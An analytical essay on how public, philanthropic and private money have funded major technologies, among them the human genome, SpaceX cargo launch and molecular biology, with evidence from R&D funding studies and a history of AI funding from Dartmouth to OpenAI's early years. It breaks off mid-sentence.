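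Celera relied on public data for its genome sequence, which seemed to have cost a tenth as much as the governments' decade-long effort. The public laboratories first cut the genome into large pieces whose position they knew, then sequenced each piece. Celera planned to skip that step, break the whole genome into random fragments and have computers join them where they overlapped. Venter (2000), in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter*, told Congress that Celera's own fragments covered 81 per cent of the genome, and that adding public data raised this to 90 per cent.

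Leaders of the public project went further. In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, Waterston, Lander and Sulston pointed out that Celera's 2001 paper contained no genome assembled from Celera's data alone. Celera had cut the public sequence into simulated fragments of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by exactly half, and mixed these with its own. Real fragments fall at random and leave gaps. To test how much the even spacing helped, the three scientists cut up chromosome 22 the same way, with enough fragments to cover every letter twice. A computer reassembled half of the chromosome into unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random fragments that covered each letter five times on average, the equivalent figure was 11,000. Celera's scientists rejected the criticism and replied that they had cut up hundreds of thousands of separate short pieces and had not carried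 over the public project's assembly. The critics were not neutral, but both sides agreed that Celera had used the public data, so its costs don't show what a private genome would have cost without a public one.

Ownership also made a difference. Public laboratories had agreed in 1996 to post their sequences online within a day. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research, but it charged drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year and required anyone with a commercial use to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, by 2003 at the latest. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, followed 1,682 genes that Celera had held under these terms. By 2009, 3 per cent of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of other genes sequenced in the same year.

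The gap might have arisen because public laboratories had sequenced the most medically important genes first. Williams therefore compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Past scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it became free. She also tracked what happened to each gene when the restrictions ended. Overall, she estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 per cent. A likely reason is that a company developing a test could not be sure of agreeing a price with Celera, especially once it had spent money on development.

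Williams did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera, which may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. Her result also does not extend to all property rights in genes. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later work.

### Orbital launch

By 2006 NASA needed another way to supply the International Space Station because the Space Shuttle would soon retire. It had traditionally paid contractors' costs plus a fee, covered any overruns and owned the hardware. For cargo, it offered fixed payments and expected companies to invest alongside it. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* puts NASA's spending in the development phase at about $800 million, up from an initial $500 million. SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded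 in 2002, received $396 million from NASA and contributed $454 million. Orbital Sciences, the other supplier to complete the programme, invested $590 million. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012.

SpaceX also drew on half a century of public rocket research. Its main engine sprays fuel into the combustion chamber using a design derived from the Apollo moon lander's engine.

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) first estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost $3.98 billion as a traditional NASA project and $1.70 billion under a more commercial approach. After visiting SpaceX and correcting the technical details, NASA staff lowered the estimates to $1.38 billion and $443 million respectively. SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million, or $390 million including the earlier, smaller Falcon 1 rocket, and NASA verified these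 costs.

The revised estimates overstate the gap by making the traditional approach three times as expensive as the commercial one. The $1.38 billion traditional estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and contingencies, all of which the commercial estimate leaves out. Without them, it falls to $900 million, about twice the commercial estimate. NASA's analysts also assumed that a commercial team would be leaner and more efficient, so their model is not evidence that it was. SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence, and it was below even the lowest estimate. The company attributed this to a small workforce, few layers of management and doing most of the work itself. It reckoned that each dollar passed to a subcontractor would really have cost $3 to $5.

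On running costs, Zapata calculates that NASA paid the two companies roughly $89,000 and $135,000 per kilogram delivered, including failed flights, compared with about $272,000 on the Shuttle. Shuttle flights also carried astronauts, so the comparison depends on how much of their cost one assigns to the cargo. But the savings have not kept growing. Space Explored's *SpaceX's market dominance has failed to save NASA money* (2025) reports that NASA paid SpaceX an average of $106 million per launch over a decade. That is half what it paid Boeing and Lockheed Martin's joint venture, but slightly more than the $103 million Boeing and Lockheed Martin charged when they competed in the 1990s. In recent years, only SpaceX had been able to bid.

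### Molecular biology

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician, in charge of its natural science grants. Weaver thought biology was ready for the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry, and in the foundation's report for 1938 he called the resulting field "molecular biology". The foundation paid for X-ray studies of proteins and for machines that separate large molecules by spinning them at high speed. Its grants supported Linus Pauling's chemistry in California and Max Perutz's work on haemoglobin in Cambridge. The historian Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), estimates that the foundation spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959, an average of less than $1 million a year.

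Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes for work on the molecular biology of the gene in the 1950s and early 1960s had received Rockefeller money at some stage. Another historian, Pnina Abir-Am, argued in 1982 that the foundation gets too much credit, because Weaver favoured equipment from physics over new biological ideas. For example, the foundation declined to fund an institute that Joseph Needham and his friends wanted to set up in Cambridge to apply mathematics and physics to the study of embryos. Kay objected instead that a few foundation officers with their own views about society had steered an entire science.

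Governments took over most of the funding after the Second World War. Britain's Medical Research Council set up a unit around Perutz in 1947, and Francis Crick and James Watson were working there when they found the structure of DNA in 1953. Investors came later. Genentech started in 1976, three years after university scientists learned to move genes between organisms, and its first venture capital was about $100,000. The company developed a way to make human insulin in bacteria, and the drug maker Eli Lilly brought the insulin to market in 1982.

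In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in their own field's riskiest experiments in moving genes around, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to work out precautions. The National Institutes of Health turned these into rules in 1976, which were mandatory for laboratories with federal grants but voluntary for companies.

### The usual order of events, and what breaks it

The six cases followed roughly the same sequence. Public or charitable money funded the early science, the state became the first big customer, and private money funded growth.

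| Technology | Who paid | Who built | Who decided | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | US government, $1.89 billion | Laboratories and industrial contractors | US government | The project's own scientists |
| Integrated circuits, 1958–78 | Companies, with the government as main early buyer | Companies | Companies, within military specifications | Military buyers at first |
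| Internet, 1966–95 | ARPA and the National Science Foundation, then investors | Universities and contractors, then companies | Public agencies and engineers, then companies | Engineers, with a federal centre from 1988 |
| Human genome, 1990–2003 | Governments, Wellcome (£210 million) and Celera's parent ($300 million or more) | Public laboratories and Celera | Each side for its own data | Rival scientists, and ethics researchers on public grants |
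| Cargo to orbit, 2006–12 | NASA, about $800 million; companies, just over $1 billion | Companies | NASA on the task, companies on the design | NASA and the aviation regulator |
| Molecular biology, 1932–82 | Rockefeller Foundation, then governments, then investors | Universities, then companies | Foundation officers, then public agencies | Scientists, then the National Institutes of Health |

Only the internet and orbital launch went through all three stages. The bomb never reached the third. Integrated circuits depart from the pattern at the first stage because a company invented the transistor, although that company had a telephone monopoly to fund its research, which few companies have had. Molecular biology had no large government customer because its first important products were medicines. Private investors began funding genome sequencing while the public project was still running,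 and the public project finished the work after Celera had stopped.

It is therefore normal for private money to pay for growth, and company dominance of frontier AI would not by itself be new. Governments usually lost control as their share of spending fell. The Pentagon could set the terms for chips when it bought all of them, but its $900 million programme failed when it bought few. Legal power did not fade in the same way. The AT&T settlement opened up a whole industry's patents without the government buying anything.

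The history of philanthropy is encouraging for donors who want to start a field. Rockefeller's money went a long way because few others were paying for that kind of biology and the equipment was affordable. The same has been partly true of AI safety research, but not of experiments that need a frontier model's computing power. Rockefeller's grants also paid for research, not for inspecting other people's work. No privately funded, independent institute did most of the checking in any of the six cases, so these histories offer little evidence that such institutes could do it for AI.

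Public money did pay for some study of the genome's dangers. Congress required the genome institute to spend at least 5 per cent of its research budget on ethical, legal and social questions, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. The funding produced much scholarship on topics such as insurance and employment, but the scholars had no power to stop anything.

### Mazzucato and her critics

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments deserve much more credit for technologies like these. She accepts that markets underfund research, but says governments have done far more than fill that gap. Agencies such as DARPA chose new fields, backed them while they were too risky for venture capital, and created new markets. Her best-known example is the iPhone, whose internet connection, satellite positioning, touchscreen and voice assistant all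 drew on publicly funded research.

Mazzucato also objects to who profited. The US Energy Department lent $465 million to the car maker Tesla and guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, which made solar panels. Taxpayers lost heavily when Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, but they had no share in Tesla's rise. She wants governments to keep equity or royalties in what they back, so that gains from the successes cover losses from the failures.

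Historians of the chip industry have reached similar conclusions about the military's role. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a study of the US armed forces and microcircuits between 1940 and 1965, describes the military's continuous effort to pay for research, build up manufacturing and create a market, and calls this effort entrepreneurship.

Alberto Mingardi, who runs a free-market think tank in Italy, replied to Mazzucato in "A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State" (2015). He and the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey followed with a book, *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They object that paying for an ingredient is different from making the product. Many firms could have used the same public research, but Apple turned it into the iPhone. They also think "entrepreneur" is the wrong word for the officials who funded the research. An entrepreneur guesses what customers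 will pay for and loses money if the guess is wrong, whereas these officials wanted better weapons and communications and didn't foresee any demand for smartphones. Taxes for public research also reduce other people's spending, they argue, and some of that money would have gone to inventions we now can't identify.

Mazzucato can answer part of this. The Pentagon did not plan the smartphone, but it did want the network and the supply of chips that the smartphone depended on. Her book also discusses state failures, including Concorde, and she points out that venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail too. The argument about lost inventions is harder to answer. AT&T's refusal to take over ARPANET suggests that private companies would not have built such a network in the 1970s. But this was one refusal, by a monopolist with a telephone system to protect, and companies in a more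 competitive market might have decided differently.

The two sides are partly talking about different roles. Mazzucato's evidence is strongest on who paid for the early science, and McCloskey and Mingardi's is strongest on who turned it into products. Neither side gives much reason to think that whoever leads in one role will be good at the other. This weakens the argument that a government should be in charge of frontier AI because governments paid for the internet.

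### Selection bias

All six of these technologies worked, which raises the problem of selection bias, the error of studying cases that were included partly because of the outcome one wants to explain. Technology histories are full of it because hardly anyone writes a popular book about a research programme that came to nothing.

A list of famous inventions shows who backed the successes, but deciding whom to trust with the next project requires knowing how often each kind of backer succeeds. Suppose that a state backs 20 projects and 8 succeed, while private investors back 200 and 32 succeed. The state succeeded 40 per cent of the time and investors only 16 per cent, but a historian who looks only at the successes may conclude that investors are better at this, because they backed four in five of them. With other numbers, the same method could wrongly favour the state.

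Governments and private investors have both had failures that are now largely forgotten. People who recommend a Manhattan Project for AI rarely mention the Pentagon's chip programme of the 1980s. Admirers of SpaceX seldom mention Iridium, a satellite telephone company that went bankrupt in 1999 after its backers had spent about $5 billion. Some failures are hidden even from historians, who cannot know what, if anything, Needham's institute would have discovered.

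Even with better data, a comparison can mislead if the genes being compared already differed in value. Celera's genes were less promising than average from the start, which made its restrictions look more harmful than they were. Sampat and Williams found that companies had patented the more valuable genes, so a simple comparison would have made patents look good for research.

A fairer record starts with everything a funder backed, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Zapata comes close to this for NASA's cargo programme. He counts a rocket that blew up as a full-price flight that delivered nothing, and he includes the $39 million, in 2017 prices, that NASA paid to Rocketplane Kistler, which dropped out early. That payment was about 4 per cent of what NASA paid the two companies that succeeded, so including it hardly changes the result in this case.

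## Measured effects of public research money

Spending statistics and studies that track the outcomes of every grant or contract in a programme include the unsuccessful research that histories of famous inventions mostly leave out. Much of this evidence comes from the United States, where official figures on who pays for research go back to 1953.

### A falling share of a growing total

The federal government's share of American spending on research and development peaked in 1964. The government paid $12.8 billion of the $19.1 billion total that year, or 67 per cent, according to *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. By 2024 the federal share had fallen to 19 per cent and companies paid 75 per cent, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*.

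Official statistics distinguish basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind, from applied research, which has a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create new or better products. The federal share of funding has fallen most in development.

| Type of work | Federal share in 1964 | Federal share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All research and development | 67% | 19% |
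| Basic and applied research together | 63% | about 32% |
| Experimental development | 69% | about 12% |

The US federal government is still the largest funder of the country's basic research. It funded 40 per cent in 2024, while companies funded 34 per cent. Its share was 58 per cent in 1953, according to NCSES's *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. The government also funded 26 per cent of applied research in 2024.

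The federal share of U.S. R&D spending fell because others spent more. In 2017 prices, federal spending rose from $78.4 billion in 1964 to $148.2 billion in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Business spending rose about sixteenfold over the same period, from $36 billion to $592 billion. Federal spending on development was about the same in 2023 ($54.5 billion) as in 1964 ($52.9 billion), also in 2017 prices, according to NCSES's *U.S. experimental development expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. Federal spending on basic and applied research more than tripled between those years.

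Federal research spending grew in dollars, but the economy grew faster, so the spending fell from nearly 1.9 per cent of national output in 1964 to about 0.6 per cent in 2024. Both measures are correct, but the falling share suggests that the state has withdrawn from research, while the growth in dollars suggests the opposite.

The federal government also funds different organizations than it once did. Companies carried out 57 per cent of federally funded research and development in 1964 and 19 per cent in 2024, while the universities' share rose from 8 per cent to 31 per cent. The government used to pay companies to develop technology such as missiles and spacecraft, and now mostly supports universities and its own laboratories.

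Federal research funding may not keep rising. NCSES puts the president's research request for the 2026 budget year at 18.5 per cent below the previous year's funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts the proposed cut at 6 per cent.

### Crowding in and crowding out

Suppose companies spend $50 million a year on research in some field and the government adds $10 million. If the companies cut their own spending to $45 million, public money has partly crowded out private money, and the total has risen by only $5 million. If they cut it to $40 million, crowding out is complete. The total is still $50 million, and only the source of the money has changed. But if they raise their spending to $53 million, public money has crowded private money in.

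Public research money could plausibly reduce or increase companies' own research spending. A grant may reduce it by paying for a project the company had already planned, helping a rival catch up, or drawing away scarce researchers. It may also encourage companies to spend more by showing which ideas are worth pursuing, training people whom companies later hire, or paying for a laboratory that a firm can also use for its own projects.

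Public and private spending can rise together because officials and investors are responding to the same promising discovery, in which case private spending would have risen anyway. To find out which effect is larger, economists therefore look for public money that arrived for reasons unrelated to a field's prospects.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" (2019), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, uses defence spending to measure how public research money affects industries in many rich countries and individual French firms. Military research budgets rise and fall with wars and politics, and these swings affect aerospace much more than, say, food processing. The economists isolated this effect by using the funding changes that each industry could expect from national defence budgets. A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research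 in the same industry by roughly 4 to 6 per cent, depending on the version of the paper. Productivity also rose, as did private research in the same industry abroad.

This is good evidence of crowding in, but it assumes that governments don't expand military research because they see a technological opening. If they do, companies may be responding to the opening rather than the money. The result is also an average across industries, most of which depend far less on a few hundred specialists than frontier AI does.

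### Medical grants and company patents

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) asked whether grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lead drug and biotechnology companies to patent more. The NIH is the world's largest single funder of research, and its rules make it unusually easy to study. Committees organised by scientific topic score each application. Separate institutes, most organised by disease, must then fund applications in order of rank until their money runs out.

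Applications just above and just below the funding cut-off are very similar, so which ones get funded is close to luck. Suppose eight applications on the cell biology of cancer fall near the line. On average, four would be funded. If six are, and each grant is worth the average $1.6 million, that research area receives a windfall of $3.2 million. Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls across 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific topic and year, using the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. They then traced company patents back to NIH grants through the scientific articles that the patents cited.

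An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced about 2.3 more patents that directly cited the funded research. But companies might have filed fewer patents of other kinds, so the economists also counted every company patent that drew on similar science, whether or not it cited an NIH project. This wider count rose by 2.7, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants, whereas complete crowding out would have left it unchanged.

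That figure is often repeated, but it is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 5.3. A second method, which compares changes in funding without relying on windfalls, gives a more precise estimate of 3.6, but is more vulnerable to bias because funders may favour research that already looks promising. The two estimates roughly agree, so a positive effect is likely, but its size remains uncertain.

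More than half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This fits Arrow's argument that the benefits of research spill over, and it makes it hard to direct science towards a chosen result. Officials also could not easily identify the most productive applications near the funding cut-off, where a better rank did not predict more articles or patents among those funded. However, other research that Azoulay and colleagues cite found that, across all funded grants, those with better scores tended to produce better results.

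They also roughly estimated what the research was worth. An extra $10 million in public funding led to 0.054 more patents on approved drugs. An approved drug has about eight patents and brings in $3.47 billion over its life, which implies about $23.4 million in sales, or $2.34 for each public dollar. Sales are not profits, and companies still had to pay for clinical trials. But the estimate also leaves out what patients gain beyond the price of a drug, and research that changes how doctors work without producing a patent.

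Patents are also a poor measure of how much companies spent. Firms might have cut their research budgets and still patented more, because publicly funded research had identified promising directions. The study therefore shows that NIH money raised private output, but not whether it raised private investment.

### Grants to small energy companies

Sabrina Howell's "Financing Innovation" (2017) also uses a cut-off, but studies grants paid directly to companies. The US Energy Department ranks small firms that apply for research grants, and Howell compared those just above the cut-off with those just below. A first award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. It also increased patenting and revenue, especially in firms that were short of money.

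Howell thinks the grant probably attracted investors because it paid for a prototype, which showed them that the technology worked, rather than because a government award impressed them. A second, much larger award of about $1 million did little to attract venture capital. Public money apparently mattered much more when a firm was still too unproven for investors than after it had something to show them.

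Comparing winners with near-winners cannot establish whether the winners took investment that would otherwise have gone to their rivals. No one would expect $150,000 to matter to a company training frontier models. The result is more relevant to a new firm or non-profit with an untested way of evaluating such models.

### War contracts, the space race and federal budgets

Some effects of public research take decades to appear and spread well beyond the funding recipients. Studies of large programmes can detect these effects, but their comparisons are weaker.

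During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicines and other urgent problems. In "America, Jump-Started" (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat examined whether the contracts had a lasting effect on where Americans invented. They compared heavily funded technologies in a county with other technologies in the same county and with the same technologies elsewhere. Patenting in the heavily funded technologies in those counties rose sharply after the war and stayed higher until at least the 1970s. New high-technology firms and jobs followed.

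The office funded research to win the war, not to develop local economies, so reverse causation is less of a worry. But it chose the most capable laboratories, and some might have pulled ahead without its money. Comparing places also can't show how much of the gain was new to the country and how much moved from elsewhere.

Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley dealt with this second problem in "Moonshot" (2025), a study of NASA's contractors. They used declassified American intelligence on Soviet space technology to identify the fields where the United States had the most reason to catch up. Counties that already had expertise in those fields received more research money during the space race, for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects. Their space-related industries then grew in output, employment and capital. Workers moved in from elsewhere, but too few to make the national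 effect much different from the local one.

Yet the gains from space race spending were about as large as those from other kinds of government spending. A road or an army base also brings jobs and business to a county. The space race therefore gives weaker support than its reputation suggests to the idea that research is especially good for growth.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated the nationwide effects of federal research spending in "The Returns to Government R&D" (2023). They studied major postwar changes in the research budgets of five large federal agencies, using only those that were not motivated by the state of the economy. Increases in non-defence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher business productivity. They estimated a return of 150 to 300 per cent, which means that an extra dollar in the nation's stock of public research adds $1.50 to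 $3 to output every year. They attributed about a quarter of business productivity growth since the war to government research. They did not find a comparable gain from defence research.

A return that high would make public research one of the best investments available, and it deserves some suspicion. Federal research budgets have seen few large changes since 1945, and the effects take many years to appear, by which time much else has happened. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The finding on defence is hard to reconcile with that of Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, although they looked at many countries and first measured private research spending, which can rise well before productivity does. The disagreement matters because about half of federal research money goes through the Defense Department.

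### Higher pay for the same scientists

Most research spending goes on salaries. In "Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?" (1998), Austan Goolsbee pointed out that the number of qualified people cannot grow quickly, so some of any extra money may go to higher pay for the same people. He compared survey data on the incomes of scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending. Incomes rose when spending did, especially among physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closest to defence. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research a public dollar buys could be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

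An extreme case shows how this works. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $100,000, half of them paid by the government and half by companies. The government adds $10 million to its $50 million budget, but nobody new can enter the field. The same 1,000 people now share $110 million, so each earns $110,000. The government employs about 545 of them, and the companies, whose budgets have not changed, can afford only about 455. Total research is unchanged, but private research has shrunk.

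Some new people do enter research, and more do so over time. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen checked whether the extra private spending only raised pay, and found that it also reflected more research staff. Goolsbee's evidence comes from national trends, which makes it hard to separate the effect of federal spending from everything else that affected engineers' pay. His argument is strongest where training takes years and demand has jumped, as in frontier AI. A large new public laboratory might hire much of its staff from companies, universities and existing safety groups, raising everyone's costs.

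Public money can also increase the supply of researchers. The National Science Board reports that the federal government was the main source of support for a quarter of American doctoral students in science, engineering and health in 2024. Training students takes longer than hiring established scientists, but it adds people to the field.

### How far the results apply to AI

Together, these studies make it likely that public research money often raises private innovation, and unlikely that it usually just replaces private money. But they mainly measure the effects of government funding, and provide little evidence on whether a government would build frontier AI better or worse than companies do. In nearly all of them, companies or universities did much or all of the work, and none compared a state laboratory with a private one trying to build the same thing.

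The sizes of the effects may not carry over to AI either. One finding is that 10 per cent more public spending raises private spending by about 5 per cent. If a government spends $40 in an industry and companies spend $60, an extra $4 of public money brings in $3 of private money. But if the government spends $1 and companies spend $99, the same percentages imply that an extra $0.10 brings in nearly $5, an implausible 50 or so private dollars for each public one.

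Frontier AI is much closer to the second case. American companies spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to the National Science Board. In 2024 the federal government spent about $58 billion on basic research across all fields. A modest public grant to a frontier developer would probably pay for work it would have done anyway. Complete crowding out is less likely in work that companies have little reason to fund, such as preventing harm to strangers, because there is less private spending to displace.

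These studies measured patents, investment, jobs and productivity. If a public programme found a way to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons, and every company adopted it for free, hardly any of the benefit would appear in these figures.

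## Who paid for AI research before 2023

AI's own long funding history is a more direct guide to who pays for it than averages across medicine, energy and defence. Company laboratories and charity paid for the field's first meeting. The US military then paid for most American AI research for about three decades. Other governments also funded AI research, and investors and large technology companies became the main funders during the 2010s.

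### Military money and its conditions

In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on making machines simulate intelligence. Warren Weaver, who had built up the foundation's molecular biology programme, and his colleague Robert Morison were sceptical, but the foundation gave $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Companies paid for their own staff to attend. IBM encouraged the field for a few years, until an internal report in about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for it.

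Military agencies paid for much of the early AI research. The Air Force funded almost all the work on Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic, and the Navy supported the perceptron, an early neural network. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project on a verbal agreement with a military-funded laboratory. The laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of its graduate students.

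These projects stayed small until 1962, when ARPA opened an office for computing research. One MIT programme spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The office's first head justified AI as a way to improve military command systems, but researchers could mostly choose their own questions for ten to fifteen years. The National Research Council found that the federal government provided the vast majority of American universities' funding for computing research.

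In 1969 Congress limited the basic research the Pentagon could fund to work with a direct and apparent military use. ARPA kept funding the main universities but asked for more reports and more tangible results. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech. One of them, Harpy, came closest to the targets and may have exceeded them. But ARPA had not fully settled beforehand how to test the programs. Some of its managers thought the effort had failed, and the agency dropped the planned second phase.

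James and Janet Baker had worked on speech in that programme as students. They took their statistical approach to IBM and then to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which left the business less than three years later. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which relied partly on government research contracts to survive its early years. Its dictation program for continuous speech went on sale in 1997, 26 years after ARPA's programme began. By then a government agency and a large company had each given up on the problem at least once.

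### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants in the early 1970s, and researchers in Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His expenses came to £491.40, according to Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*

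The council published his survey, with comments from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill saw respectable though disappointing progress in automating practical tasks and in modelling the brain. He saw much less progress in building robots, which he treated as the link between the two. He therefore doubted that AI was a single field. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each step faces a hundred possible sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten, so a faster computer soon stops helping.

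British funders and academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the government ended support for it at most universities, though work continued at Edinburgh and a few other places. Agar shows that the council had given Lighthill an early steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) links this to the council's concerns about cost. The council may therefore have used Lighthill's report to justify caution it already felt. In the United States, the report helped prompt a Pentagon review, after which ARPA moved money from robotics to work with defined military purposes.

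Lighthill was right that the programs of his day could not cope with large problems, but he underestimated how much the field could eventually do. He called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and thought reading handwriting was completely out of reach. By the late 1990s Dragon was selling its dictation program and banks were using a neural network from Bell Laboratories to read handwritten cheques. Funders had good reason to follow Lighthill's advice if they needed results within ten years, but not if they could wait twenty-five.

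### Two expensive programmes of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project to build computers that would use many processors in parallel to draw conclusions by applying logical rules to stored knowledge. The government spent more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) over ten years, and electronics companies lent researchers to a central institute. The engineers built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers needed special ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

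Fear of Japanese success led Britain and the United States to spend more. Britain's Alvey Programme, which included about £200 million of public money for information technology, brought back large-scale AI funding a decade after the Lighthill report. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. The agency promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. According to the National Research Council, Strategic Computing required fundamental advances, whereas Apollo mainly applied established science.

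About 60 per cent of the programme's money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors, which had trouble meeting the promised milestones. Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share going to applied work rose from 58 to 69 per cent.

Private investors followed the government into AI. They backed companies selling expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, and expensive computers designed to run the AI programming language LISP. Cheaper general-purpose workstations soon destroyed the market for LISP machines. Public funding had attracted private investment, consistent with the studies of defence spending, but much of that investment went into products that failed.

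Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe the programme as a failed quest for machine intelligence. The programme did pay for useful work on speech and parallel computing. At Carnegie Mellon University, DARPA also funded a van that a small neural network learned to steer in 1989. According to Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, DARPA returned to some of these aims in the 2000s, with races that led to the first self-driving cars and a project that produced Apple's assistant Siri.

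Japan and the United States both spent most of their AI funding on logic and hand-written rules. Research on neural networks, the approach behind today's models, continued on much smaller grants.

### Canada keeps neural networks going

Geoffrey Hinton studied neural networks as a doctoral student in Edinburgh during the Lighthill controversy and then went to California for work. In 1987 he moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto, partly because he disliked depending on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is funded by both government and private donors, gave him support that freed him from most teaching.

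In 2004 CIFAR began a programme on neural networks, led by Hinton. Its members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. Most computer scientists then thought that networks with many layers were too hard to train, and there was no product for investors to fund. CIFAR paid mainly for meetings and researchers' time, while Canada's research councils paid for students and equipment.

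In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Their network's error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. They had trained it in about six days on two video-game graphics cards, which an ordinary university grant could pay for.

This is the best case for patient public funding in AI's history, but it calls for the same caution as the famous inventions discussed earlier. CIFAR also backed subjects that had no comparable effect, and most public funders elsewhere had preferred other kinds of AI. Canada also kept little of the commercial benefit. When its government announced a C$125 million national AI strategy in 2017, Hinton was already working part-time for Google.

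### DeepMind and the price of computing power

Private money arrived within weeks of the 2012 contest. Google won an auction with a $44 million bid for a company that had no product and consisted of Hinton and his two students, as Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021).

A few investors had backed AI earlier. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at a London neuroscience unit funded by a charity, the Gatsby Foundation, and founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. They thought that at a university they would have to spend years teaching and applying for grants before they could assemble a large team. DeepMind's backers included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Musk has said he invested to monitor the technology, not for the return.

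Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis wanted to use Google's computers and spend less time raising money, and the sale let him do both. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. As part of the sale, the founders obtained promises about ethical oversight and military use. But Google had the final say, and when the founders later sought more independence, it refused and ended the talks in 2021.

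### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit counterweight to Google. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless, and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024).

Donors gave $137 million in cash, or about 14 per cent of the $1 billion pledged. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024) also lists computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. The founders had said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the pledge in the first few years, so the shortfall does not mean every donor broke a promise. Musk gave $38 million, more than the $30 million over five years that Altman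 had first requested, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. But he withheld funding in late 2017 while demanding control of a planned for-profit company, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, had to cover salaries.

OpenAI's founders decided that donations would not be enough because competitive research had come to need much more computing power. In early 2016 Sutskever thought good researchers mattered more than huge computers, but emails in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) show that his view had changed by June 2017. A large cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not finish a single big experiment sooner, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to split one experiment across hundreds of chips. Sutskever estimated that this made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times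 larger.

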